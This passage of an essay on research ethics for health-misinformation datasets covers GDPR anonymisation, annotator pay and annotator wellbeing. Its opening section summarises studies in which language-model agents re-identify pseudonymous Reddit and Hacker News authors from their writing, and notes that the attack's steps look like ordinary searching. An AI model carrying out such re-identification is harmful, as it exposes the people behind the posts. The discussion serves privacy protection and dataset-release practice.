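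People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the team split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and asked a model to match them up. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more. Someone who appears in a misinformation dataset with a single post is much more like the first group. A larger pool of candidates gives less protection than one might expect. When the team searched for known people among Hacker News accounts, enlarging the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced recall only from 68% to 55%.

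One of their tests is closer to a research release. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, redacting parts of the transcripts to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. They had to check these matches by hand, so the numbers are uncertain. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify because their published papers describe the same projects, whereas a parent on a vaccine forum has no such public record. But the redacted transcripts still contained enough information to identify some people.

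An agent can learn little from a single post unless its exact wording is available. In that case, anyone can search for the wording, find the account and give the agent its entire history. I would worry most about the wording after a team deletes usernames, because it can be used to find everything else.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about technical defences. Platforms could limit bulk downloads, and model providers could watch for misuse, but the separate steps of the attack look like ordinary summarising and searching. A language model can also rewrite text to remove revealing details, but the studies they cite found that such details often remain even after careful cleaning. They also cite Nyffenegger et al., who found that the best models of the time struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so thorough editing may still work for some kinds of document.

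They suggest that researchers check, before releasing a dataset, whether an agent can identify the people in it. Testing this on real posters would mean identifying them, so Lermen and colleagues avoided testing truly pseudonymous Reddit and Hacker News accounts. A team could instead add posts by colleagues who have agreed to take part, and see whether an agent identifies those colleagues.

### The European legal test

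The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a team that has really anonymised its posts avoids most of the regulation's duties. Under its preamble, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Mondaq lists the relevant factors, including cost, time, the technology available when the data are processed and how that technology is developing. In *Breyer*, which Keller and Heckman (2025) quote, the Court of Justice said that a means does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

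The Court returned to the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and collected comments from them. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025) explains that the SRB replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took up their complaint.

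In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, which would seem to cover a post about vaccines. It also held that coded data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", so the same file can be personal data for the sender but not for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (Clifford Chance, 2025) notes that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects them, so a research team cannot avoid that duty by replacing usernames with codes before sharing.

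The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* points out that courts must interpret that regulation in line with the GDPR. The firm reads the judgment more strictly than Clifford Chance does, saying that organisations may treat coded data as non-personal only when nobody in the processing chain has a realistic means of identifying people.

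The difference between these readings matters when one university sends a file to another, but it matters little when a team posts a file for anyone to download. Anyone with a search engine can then look up a sentence from a post and may find its author's account in seconds, for free, and no law forbids the search. A public corpus of verbatim posts would therefore have great difficulty passing the test, at least for posts that are still online or in an archive.

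Finding a username may not identify the person behind it if they used the account once and abandoned it. However, the GDPR's definition of personal data mentions online identifiers, and many accounts reveal a town, a job or a child's name somewhere in their history. A corpus of a thousand posts will almost certainly contain some authors whom a determined reader could identify, so a team cannot call the whole corpus anonymous.

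The answer can also change over time, because the test takes account of available technology. A reworded post that was safe enough when identifying the poster took an investigator several hours may not be safe now that an agent can attempt it for a few dollars.

### What recent studies release

Some teams that study sensitive posts on Reddit take much more care than the legal minimum in the United States requires. Besides *r/ADHD*, *What Parents Can See* and Mehjabin and colleagues, a useful comparison is Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the Narratives*, who classified posts from four forums about drugs. They made different choices about what to publish:

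| Study | Excerpts in the paper | Post IDs | Labels on individual posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r/ADHD* | Reworded and tested by searching | Withheld | Withheld |
| *What Parents Can See* | Reworded | Released | Withheld |
| Mehjabin and colleagues | Composites | Replaced with made-up numbers | Withheld |
| Bouzoubaa and colleagues | Reworded, with drug names removed | Released | Released |

It takes little effort to search for a reworded post and see whether the original turns up, and Reagle's results suggest that this catches the most common mistakes. But the test protects only the few excerpts in the paper, and it shows only that a search engine did not find the original that day. An attacker who compared meanings across an archived copy of the forum might find it. The advice to hide the source does not work for *r/ADHD*, because the paper is about one named subreddit.

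A composite combines several people's accounts, so no single person wrote it. But readers cannot check it against anything, and must trust that the researchers did not shape it to fit the conclusions they wanted. Reagle notes that invented details can lead to suspicions of fraud. Mehjabin and colleagues also left their smallest forum, with only 12 relevant posts, out of comparisons between groups, because a figure based on so few people might identify one of them.

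Releasing post IDs instead of text gives authors limited protection, because an ID leads straight to the post and its author's username. Since the researchers do not publish the text, someone who deletes a post also removes it from any later reconstruction of the dataset that relies on Reddit, though archives may still hold the original. Bouzoubaa and colleagues attach labels to their IDs, so a person who looks one up learns that researchers classed the author's experience as, for example, drug dependency. *What Parents Can See* avoids this by withholding labels, but that would do little for a dataset made up only of misinformation, because a post's inclusion shows that researchers judged it false.

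Posts on an ID list can also become unavailable. *r/ADHD* began with 815,506 posts and dropped 356,411 of them (44%) because authors had deleted them or moderators had removed them. The loss could be greater for health misinformation, since moderators may remove the posts that the dataset is meant to preserve. A team repeating the Texas experiment from IDs in a few years might find only the milder claims.

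Reworded text lasts longer, but it can change the results. The Texas system uses the post itself as a search query, so different words may retrieve different evidence and produce a different reply. Classifiers learn from slang and spelling, which rewording tends to remove. A slight softening can also change the correct label. "That jab gave him epilepsy" is a factual claim, while "I worry that the jab caused his epilepsy" is closer to a report of a fear. Models are sensitive to small changes elsewhere in their input too. When Mehjabin and colleagues reworded their labelling criteria and reversed the order of the documents, an average of 6.3% of labels changed.

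For posts from support forums, restricted access seems the best compromise. The team keeps the exact wording and shares it with researchers who agree not to look for the people who wrote the posts and to remove posts on request, so others can repeat the experiment on the same text. However, someone has to handle applications for years, and people without a university post may find it hard to get access. Alternatively, the team can run other people's models on its own computers and send back only the scores. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a restricted release of coded posts is also easier to defend legally than a public one, but the defence is weak if the recipient can search for the wording. A contractual promise may also carry less weight than a legal prohibition.

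Restricted storage does not cover posts sent to an outside company for labelling. Both *r/ADHD* and *What Parents Can See* labelled their posts with OpenAI models through the company's paid service, so the text left the university's systems. According to both papers, the company's terms exclude training on such data by default. To honour later deletions, a team can reissue its dataset without those posts and require everyone who holds a copy to update it, but this works only if the team knows who has copies.

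### The claim made for the Texas dataset

Anik and colleagues say that they collected no personally identifiable information and that they anonymised users' identities. These statements do not fit together well, because a team can only anonymise identities that it has. Most likely, Reddit's API supplied usernames along with the posts and the team deleted them. Removing direct identifiers like this is worth doing, but it is the weakest of the four procedures.

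Their paper does not specify, in its main text or ethics statement, whether the public files contain the original wording, reworded text or post IDs. This omission matters less to the anonymisation claim than it might seem, because a search for the original wording leads to the author and an ID leads there directly. Only heavy rewording or summarising could support the claim, and the paper describes neither. Either would also make the dataset a poor basis for training a classifier.

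The team also says it removed sensitive information before analysis. It is hard to see how this could be literally true of posts about HIV, vaccine injuries and pregnancy, because their subject is sensitive health information. The team may mean that it removed phone numbers and email addresses, but it doesn't say so.

Errors in the labels make it more serious that posts can be traced to the people who wrote them. The classifier that labelled most of the posts had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 out of 1. Some people whose posts were labelled as misinformation have therefore probably not spread any, and a reader who traced their posts could not tell. The open licence also makes it hard to correct such errors in every copy.

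A more accurate statement, two or three sentences long, could say that the team removed usernames, that readers may still be able to trace posts through their wording, and how an author can ask for a post to be taken out. It would sound less reassuring than the published version, but the mother in the support forum could act on it.

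## Fair pay for annotators

Annotators are the only people affected by a counterspeech project whom the researchers normally pay. According to the ethics statement by Anik and colleagues, theirs earned an average of $15 an hour. People who argue about whether such a figure is fair appeal to four different standards:

- The legal minimum is the lowest hourly wage that the law lets an employer pay in a given place.
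- A local living wage covers rent, food, healthcare and other ordinary costs for someone who works full time in that place. It is often higher than the legal minimum.
- Equal pay for equal work means that two annotators who label the same posts equally well earn the same, whether they live in Dallas or Lagos.
- A share in the value created ties pay to what the labels turn out to be worth, for example through a bonus if a company sells a product built on them.

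Papers that mention "fair pay" usually mean the legal minimum. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) describe a general consensus that paying at least the minimum hourly wage is fair and leaves no further ethical concern. Most of the papers they checked did not mention pay. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also uses a minimum wage as its floor.

The legal minimum wage is an odd benchmark because in the United States it does not apply to most of this work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting how people label datasets, explains that crowdworkers count as independent contractors, whom the federal minimum-wage law does not cover. A team that pays them the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour therefore pays more than that law requires. But employees on that wage are generally also paid for training and for waiting on shift, while contractors often are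 not.

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a treaty on work found through digital platforms. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the treaty covers online data labelling and requires governments to ensure workers are correctly classified. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### From a price per post to an hourly wage

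Most platforms pay by the task, so researchers have to work out the hourly wage. Suppose a team pays 15 cents a post for batches of 30 posts, or $4.50 a batch. Annotators take 8 minutes to read the instructions for each batch and 20 minutes to label it, and the team rejects one batch in ten without paying for it.

| What the calculation includes | Average pay per batch | Minutes | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
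| Labelling only | $4.50 | 20 | $13.50 |
| Labelling and instructions | $4.50 | 28 | $9.64 |
| Labelling, instructions and rejected batches | $4.05 | 28 | $8.68 |

A paper could truthfully report pay of $13.50 an hour even though annotators earned an average of $8.68 for each hour they spent. If the rejected batches come mostly from a few people, someone who has three in ten rejected earns $6.75 an hour, which is below the federal minimum wage.

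An average hourly wage can also hide low pay for slower annotators. If one annotator labels the batch in 12 minutes and another in 36, the first earns $22.50 an hour and the second $7.50, for an average of $15. Including the 8 minutes of instructions, the slower one earns $6.14 an hour. That person may be the more careful of the two, since checking a health claim properly takes time.

The time estimate may be little more than a guess. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) aimed for $10 an hour, set its prices from an average reading speed of 250 words a minute, and checked the result partly against the time a biomedical expert needed. Neither is a safe guide for misinformation, because annotators have to look claims up and are not experts. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of how people label stories in text, is easier to check. Each student received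 €912.60 for 488 documents at an expected 4 minutes each and 104 at an expected 10. That comes to about 50 hours, or €18.30 an hour, and readers who think 4 minutes is too short can recalculate the rate.

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, and checks this afterwards using the median time participants took. If a researcher pays £2 for a study that should take 20 minutes and the median time is 40, the hourly rate drops from £6 to £3 and the researcher has to make up the difference. This catches bad estimates, but in a study that pays exactly the minimum, about half the participants still earn less than it because they take longer than the median.

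Prolific's rules also leave some work unpaid. Researchers don't have to pay people who run out of time or who withdraw from a study, which Prolific calls "returning" it. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrase in news interviews, the researchers asked some annotators to return the study instead of formally withholding their pay, which they concede had the same effect in practice.

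### What crowdworkers earn

The best-known pay figures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk and are now about ten years old. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) used a browser plugin to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25.

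The average requester, the site's term for someone who posts tasks, nevertheless paid $11.58 an hour. The gap arose because low-paying requesters posted far more tasks and because workers spent unpaid time searching for tasks, doing work that requesters rejected and working on tasks they never submitted. Excluding that unpaid time raises the median wage only to $3.18 an hour, so low pay per task seems to have mattered more.

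Pay on Prolific also looks poor in newer data, though these are harder to interpret. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, surveyed 1,632 Prolific workers in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. On average, they earned £22 to £24 in their most recent working week and reported about nine hours of work, including time spent searching and waiting. Dividing the averages gives roughly £2.30 to £2.60 an hour. A few people reported very long hours, perhaps because they left the site open while doing something else, so the typical worker probably earned more per hour.

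The same workers said they would expect about £17 from an uninterrupted session of 2.3 hours, or £7.40 an hour. This suggests that they spend much of their time waiting, which no individual researcher pays for. About 79% of them had another job, so few depended on Prolific alone. But Prolific's minimum of £6 an hour was only about half of Britain's legal minimum wage for adults, which was £11.44 when the survey began. According to Haycraft Mee (2022), Prolific raised its minimum from £5 in April 2022, after leaving it unchanged since 2014. It has not raised the minimum since.

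Workers at contractors for large technology companies earn more per hour and still struggle. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for only 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid when there were none. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers are probably over-represented.

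### The $15 in the Texas project

Anik and colleagues paid $15 an hour, the median wage in the union's survey. That is about twice the federal minimum, and *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that Mechanical Turk workers commonly ask for $15. The rate seems respectable for a few dozen hours of extra work, but it would be a poor wage for someone living on it.

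The statement leaves out where the annotators live, which matters because $15 is below the legal minimum in some American cities but would be a very good wage in Nairobi. The team worked in Texas and recruited people with backgrounds in information science, so the annotators may well have been local students or colleagues. In that case, the pay was well above the legal minimum.

It also does not specify which hours count. Besides labelling, annotators had to learn the guidelines and discuss the posts they disagreed on. Someone who labelled 480 posts at three minutes each would have worked 24 hours and earned $360. If training and discussion took six more unpaid hours, the real rate would have been $12 an hour. Discussion was a necessary part of the work because it decided the final label on the disputed posts.

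"On average" could mean that the team paid everyone $15, paid some people more than others, or paid by the post and converted the result into an hourly figure. The statement gives one average for two different jobs, labelling posts and rating replies. With so few annotators, the team could easily have reported the lowest hourly rate anyone earned.

Nothing in the paper suggests that the team withheld pay from annotators who were outvoted, and people a university recruits directly do not spend hours looking for the next task. The real rate may therefore have been close to $15.

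### Lower pay in poorer countries

Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025) paid much less for *CROSSNEWS-UA* and reported the pay in much more detail. Annotators on the crowdwork site Toloka compared pairs of news articles, at least one of them in Ukrainian, and explained in writing how the events differed. The team aligned pay with Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour to balance fair wages against a limited grant. Each accepted task paid 26 cents and took 9.06 minutes on average, or about $1.72 an hour.

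A rejected task paid 15 cents if its written explanation was sound, which works out to $0.99 an hour. Paying for honest work that failed a check is better than paying nothing, but this rate is below the minimum the team had chosen. The project's budget, whose rows do not quite add up to its total, suggests that roughly 870 tasks were paid at this rate and 1,270 were accepted. Average pay across both groups was about $1.43 an hour, or less if the unpaid training phase is counted. Of the 43 people who submitted work in training, 14 never reached the main task.

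The project rejected work mainly when an annotator disagreed with two others. That would be a bad rule for health misinformation, where the outvoted annotator may be the one who read the source properly. Annotators who know they lose money for disagreeing will start guessing what the others will say.

The annotators who did the Ukrainian work seem to have liked it, rating the main project 4.98 out of 5. Ratings like this show that the job compared well with the other tasks on offer, but a job can do that without paying fairly.

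The main defence of such rates is that money goes further in some countries. Paying American wages everywhere could also draw teachers and nurses into labelling, and a fixed grant would cover fewer languages. These points justify some difference in pay, but not one this large, since prices in Ukraine are lower than in Texas but not nine times lower. The budget argument is also weak for small projects. Labelling the whole Ukrainian dataset cost less than $500, so tripling every payment would have added less than $1,000.

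A minimum wage is also the wrong comparison for skilled work. *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Multi-label Emotion Understanding* (2024) paid about $6 an hour, which it describes as nearly what people with a master's degree earn in Ethiopia. Pay based on local earnings for skilled work is still unequal across countries, but it recognizes that checking a medical claim in two languages takes skill. It seems a sensible floor for annotating misinformation. The bilingual transcribers for *AfriSwitch* (2026), a speech-recognition benchmark for African languages, earned $10 to $50 an hour, which the paper describes as above local market rates.

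Tying pay to the legal minimum wage produces odd results even between rich countries. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a project on training models in social skills, paid annotators over $9 an hour in the United States and over $14.50 in Britain for the same work, because it based each rate on the national minimum.

Researchers can also ask annotators what the work is worth and agree on pay with them before it starts. This gives annotators a say, and they know better than the researchers how long the work takes. Negotiation protects people less when they badly need the job and bid low to get it, so it works best with a stated minimum.

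Many such projects report pay so vaguely that it is hard to judge whether it was fair. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in African languages, cites "international wage standards", but there is no single international wage. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of Kenyan speech, lists detailed pay rates, including rates per sentence, and paid transcribers about $38 an hour. If that means an hour of audio, which can easily take four hours to transcribe, they may have earned less than $10 per hour of work.

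### Inducement, credit and volunteers

High pay can lead annotators to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, which is a reasonable concern when they can earn several times the local wage by reading distressing material. But lowering the pay doesn't reduce the risk, so a task that is too harmful to do for $20 an hour is also too harmful to do for $5. Low pay also passes the work to those who need money most.

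Annotators' freedom to stop depends more on how they are paid than on how much. An annotator who earns $20 for each hour worked can stop after any post and keep their earnings, but one who gets $200 only on finishing 500 posts would get nothing for stopping at post 450, and will probably carry on.

Low pay also affects who takes part. Prolific cites research suggesting that studies of up to 15 minutes should pay roughly $12.50 an hour, and half-hour studies about $16 an hour, to avoid attracting only a narrow part of the participant pool. Prolific has a financial interest in this advice because it charges researchers a fee on what they pay. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives* describes earlier research as divided on whether paying above the minimum wage improves answer quality, so the case for better pay should not rest on quality.

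Some annotators may not want to be paid. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that 24% of the papers it reviewed relied on unpaid volunteers, while 34% did not mention wages. Volunteering seems fine when people know what the project is for and can leave at any time. It has a drawback for misinformation projects, because people who volunteer to label vaccine posts probably have strong views about vaccines.

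Academics may prefer authorship credit to pay. In *MultiMUC* (2024), a dataset for extracting information from news in several languages, some annotators were co-authors who worked unpaid, while undergraduates earned about 29 cents a task. Authorship is valuable to someone building a research career and is one of the few ways annotators share in the value of a dataset, but it is worth very little to most crowdworkers. Students may also find it hard to refuse a supervisor who offers credit instead of wages.

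Researchers can pay all annotators and name those who want to be named. The Texas annotators remain anonymous, which protects them from anyone angry about a label but gives them no public credit. Pay is the only reward the paper mentions.

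## Protecting annotators from harm and asking their consent

*Beyond Fair Pay* mainly argues that an hourly wage doesn't protect annotators from harm the work may cause. Shmueli and colleagues reviewed 6,776 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of those mentioned an ethics board.

One argument for protecting annotators starts from the Belmont principles, which cover everything that research does to people. A task that gives someone nightmares raises a question of beneficence, whatever the wage, and a task that exposes a worker's politics or identity raises a question of respect for persons. Researchers therefore have to consider how each task could affect annotators, even where the law does not count them as human subjects.

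Crowdwork can differ from other unpleasant jobs because a worker may find out what a task contains only by opening it, and then has no colleagues to talk to. Nurses and police officers see worse things than most annotators do, and few people think this wrongs them if they chose the job and earn a good wage. But a nurse knows what the job involves, trains for it and can take sick leave.

The paper is weaker on evidence, since it lists risks without measuring how common they are. Its main example of actual harm comes from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. In 2000, people annotating broadcast news there reported feeling intensely irritated and overwhelmed, and having nightmares about the task.

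### Distress, personal triggers and privacy

Most of what researchers know about distress comes from studies of content moderators, who decide what a platform should remove. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that link this work to burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators may spend their days on violence and sexual abuse, often in images or video. Most vaccine posts contain nothing like that, so the findings may not apply to people who label health claims, whose distress is probably milder.

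Health misinformation can be unpleasant to read in bulk. Some of it describes dying children or warns readers that they have poisoned themselves. Song and colleagues list forums that include r/vaccineautismevidence and r/CoronavirusCirclejerk. Judging by the names, the first collects frightening stories and the second makes fun of the pandemic. People who study replies to misinformation also read abuse from those arguing against it. For *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation* (2023), two students labelled 754 Twitter replies to vaccine misinformation, and 288 of the replies were rude.

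The same post may bore one annotator and be very painful for another. Someone whose father died of Covid-19 may find it hard to read jokes about the disease. An annotator whose sister had a serious reaction to a vaccine may find the work harder still, because the Texas guidelines counted "unverified" claims as misinformation and she might have to put that label on a story much like her sister's. Researchers cannot predict who will be distressed, and asking annotators for their medical histories would also be intrusive. It is better to describe the posts precisely and let people decide whether to take part.

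Annotators can also lose some of their privacy. Shmueli and colleagues explain that Amazon Mechanical Turk gives each worker a fixed ID, which Amazon also uses for the person's account on its other sites. A web search for the ID could lead to product reviews and from there to a name, yet one 2015 paper printed workers' IDs in a figure that ranked them. Researchers also learn something about an annotator's politics, and perhaps their health, if that person keeps marking attacks on vaccines as accurate. Dhanuka and colleagues knew from the start that two of their raters were vaccine-hesitant, because they chose them for that reason.

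Protecting annotators' privacy can conflict with good scientific practice. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026) looks back on twenty years of building datasets and recommends releasing each annotator's labels separately, along with a summary of the annotators' backgrounds, so that others can see where they disagreed. That works with hundreds of annotators, but with five, as in the Texas project, colleagues could probably work out who gave which labels.

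### Coming to believe the posts

People tend to judge a claim as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues, who asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then asked again two and four weeks later, mixing old statements with new ones. People rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether they were true or false. The most common explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

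Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, as happens when disappointing results go unpublished. After correcting for this, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect. Earlier research they review found the effect in people of all levels of cognitive ability, and even in people who knew enough to reject the claim, though not reliably for extremely implausible statements. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, still found the effect after a month in a study of 567 people.

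Repetition also affects belief in claims about vaccines. In an experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen invented anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 among people who had seen them once. Their intentions to get vaccinated did not change to match. This is somewhat reassuring for annotators, although they may read versions of the same claim dozens of times. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites evidence that the first few repetitions add the most to belief.

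The closest evidence on annotators comes from two experiments with content moderators at TaskUs, a company that reviews content for technology firms. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Most of the moderators were in India and the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 Covid-19 headlines were, half of them false. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of 48 headlines, including the original 16. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the increase was about the same for true and false headlines.

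In the second experiment, the researchers asked some of the 239 moderators to rate accuracy instead of interest when they first saw the headlines. Repetition no longer raised these moderators' belief in the false headlines. Lin and colleagues had already found the same thing in samples of 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines.

These experiments used written health claims, so they apply to vaccine posts much better than research on graphic material. They also suggest that labelling misinformation partly protects annotators, because they have to think about accuracy from the start. The Texas annotators went further and looked claims up. But Lin and colleagues showed each headline once before testing belief in it, while an annotator may read hundreds of posts over several weeks. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs, which benefits if a one-line instruction solves the problem.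 The team registered its plans in advance, though, which makes it harder to select favourable results.

Ye and colleagues found that a general warning that some statements may be false does not reliably reduce the effect, so a notice at the top of an annotation task is probably a poor substitute for asking about accuracy. The two student coders for *Insta-VAX* (2021), a dataset of Instagram posts about vaccines, studied government and scientific webpages on common false claims before they started. This was meant to improve the labels, but it may have protected the students as well.

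### People who rate the replies

Shmueli and colleagues found that 43% of the crowdsourced tasks in their sample asked workers to evaluate something, usually text, and 34% asked them to label it. Evaluators in a counterspeech project also read the false posts, but they judge how polite or effective the replies are. This makes them more like the moderators who rated headlines for interest than those who rated them for accuracy.

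A good reply corrects the post and presumably offsets some of its effect, but the reply may be wrong too. Even the best system tested by Anik and colleagues fell short of full marks for factual accuracy, and a polite, well-written reply that cites trusted sources could easily convince a rater of an error. A reply can also persuade raters as intended. One of the vaccine-hesitant raters hired by Dhanuka and colleagues might have changed their mind about a vaccine because of a task they took on to earn a few pounds. That might be good for their health, but they had agreed only to rate texts.

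The research team should tell raters beforehand that the replies are meant to persuade. Afterwards, the team should debrief them by explaining what the study did and correcting any false beliefs it caused. One page could list the false claims the raters read and the errors the team found in the replies, with sources.

The drawback of a debriefing is that it repeats the false claims. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which labeling claims "false" removed the illusory truth effect, but labeling them as disputed by fact-checkers did little. Researchers should therefore tell raters outright which claims are false. Raters who read a hundred vaccine posts with persuasive replies need a debriefing, but those who spent an hour comparing grammar probably don't.

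### Whether taking part is voluntary

Anik and colleagues write in their ethics statement that annotators took part voluntarily. The value of that assurance depends on what would have happened to an annotator who wanted to stop, which they do not explain.

Students often do this work. Two students labelled the rude replies to vaccine tweets, and for *Insta-VAX*, an undergraduate and a graduate student trained by a senior researcher settled the labels on about 5,000 posts. Neither paper reports whether the students depended on the researchers for grades, references or a place in the lab. If they did, refusing would have been awkward even without pressure. Someone outside the project could recruit students and not tell the supervisor who declined. This is better than barring students from the work, which many are happy to do and which gives them useful experience and income.

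People on crowdwork platforms can refuse any task, but they may lose pay if they stop halfway. One task designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues told workers that quitting would not affect them negatively, although those who quit lost their pay. Platforms also score workers, and the scores determine which jobs they can get. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%, a common kind of requirement. Workers may finish a task that upsets them to protect their score.

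Consent means little unless annotators see a few typical posts before they decide, can skip a post without giving a reason, and are paid for the time they have worked if they stop. Even a team that pays per finished batch can pay for a partial one.

### What task designers disclose

Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, 16 from industry and seven from universities. Most had worked on hate speech or stereotypes, and four had worked on misinformation. They had few common standards. Some thought an accurate description of the task was enough warning, and one relied on keywords such as "toxicity". Others mentioned sensitive material without saying what it was. A few named the content and the emotions it might provoke.

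Vague warnings are the least useful kind for someone with a personal trigger. A bereaved annotator who reads "This task contains sensitive material" cannot tell whether the posts contain swearing or describe people dying on ventilators.

The designers kept their warnings vague partly because they feared that detailed ones would bias workers' answers or drive too many workers away. Others believed that warnings improved the data, and one had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Nobody interviewed had compared the two approaches in an experiment, so both sides were relying on their impressions. The fear of bias seems weak for health posts, because knowing in advance that the posts are about vaccine injuries is unlikely to change the answers of an annotator who checks claims against the WHO's website.

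The designers also knew little about the harm they caused. One had stopped collecting feedback because they believed workers exaggerate their complaints. Another pointed out that the platform showed its feedback form only to people who finished the task, so those who left because the content upset them could not say so. To reach those workers, a third had added a pop-up that asked for comments when someone tried to leave. One designer received a message from a worker who said the task had given him PTSD.

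### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Of the precautions that could help people who label vaccine posts, only the accuracy question has support from the controlled experiments described above, and most of the others are customary practice. Researchers have also proposed blurring images, showing them in grey and muting sound, but those techniques don't help with written posts.

Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) gave the annotators who labelled toxic memes for *STEMTOX* at most 50 memes a day. They also ran daily 15-minute wellbeing sessions with online activities suggested by the WHO. They did not measure whether the limit or the sessions helped.

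The limit of 50 memes a day spread out the annotators' exposure without reducing it. Twelve annotators shared 6,300 memes, and three people labelled each one, or 1,575 memes per person. In a second round they sorted the 4,854 memes they had found toxic, or about 1,210 each. At 50 a day, the two rounds would take at least 56 days. Spreading out the exposure may well help, but showing each person fewer memes would be a surer way to limit harm.

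The wellbeing sessions took place in the project's daily team meeting. Two PhD researchers closely supervised the annotators, who were all Master's or PhD students. A student who was struggling might not want to say so in that meeting.

Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) took a more formal approach in *Directed Social Regard*. Their annotators read posts from extremist and misogynist communities, among other sources. Because of the risk to mental health, the team obtained separate approvals for the annotation study from an IRB and a human research protection office, and every annotator signed a consent form. They hired four temporary workers through a staffing agency for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. The annotators met the researchers in group sessions to refine definitions and discuss difficult cases. The team did not present these sessions as support, though talking about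 a horrible post with others who have read it may be a relief.

Ethics approval requires somebody outside the project to ask about the risk to annotators before the work starts, though it does not make the posts less upsetting. Zaghouani recommends that approval for mental-health projects explicitly cover annotators' wellbeing, and also calls for daily limits, a clear way to opt out, mental-health resources and sharing difficult items across a team. These recommendations summarise customary practice well, and they come from long experience rather than trials.

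Fewer papers mention breaks. Oguine, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How the Internet Facilitates Adverse Childhood Experiences for Youth*, report taking "adequate breaks" while reading teenagers' posts about abuse and self-harm. They were researchers analysing their own data, and nothing suggests that they lost money by resting. A crowdworker paid per task loses money during every break, so advice to take breaks means little unless the pay covers them. None of these projects reports paying annotators for breaks.

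Respect for persons requires that annotators know what they are about to read and be able to stop, whether or not this makes them feel better. Daily limits and wellbeing sessions are meant only to reduce harm, so the lack of evidence that they work matters more. Researchers who use them could at least ask annotators a few questions about their wellbeing before, during and after the work, and publish the answers.

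### Replacing annotators with language models

A model can label thousands of posts without anyone having to read them. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which uses the same Reddit collection as the Texas team, shows how this may work in practice. It ran a further check with GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, followed by human review with web searches. These checks kept 769 of the 1,161 posts originally marked as misinformation. Some of the other 392 were probably errors, while others may have been correctly labelled but of little use.

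People still labeled the first 1,000 posts before the model was used, and they reviewed its output. Three annotators then checked a sample of 100 posts, and any two of them agreed on 87.4% of these on average. The model seems to have improved the quality of the labels but done little to reduce how much people had to read.

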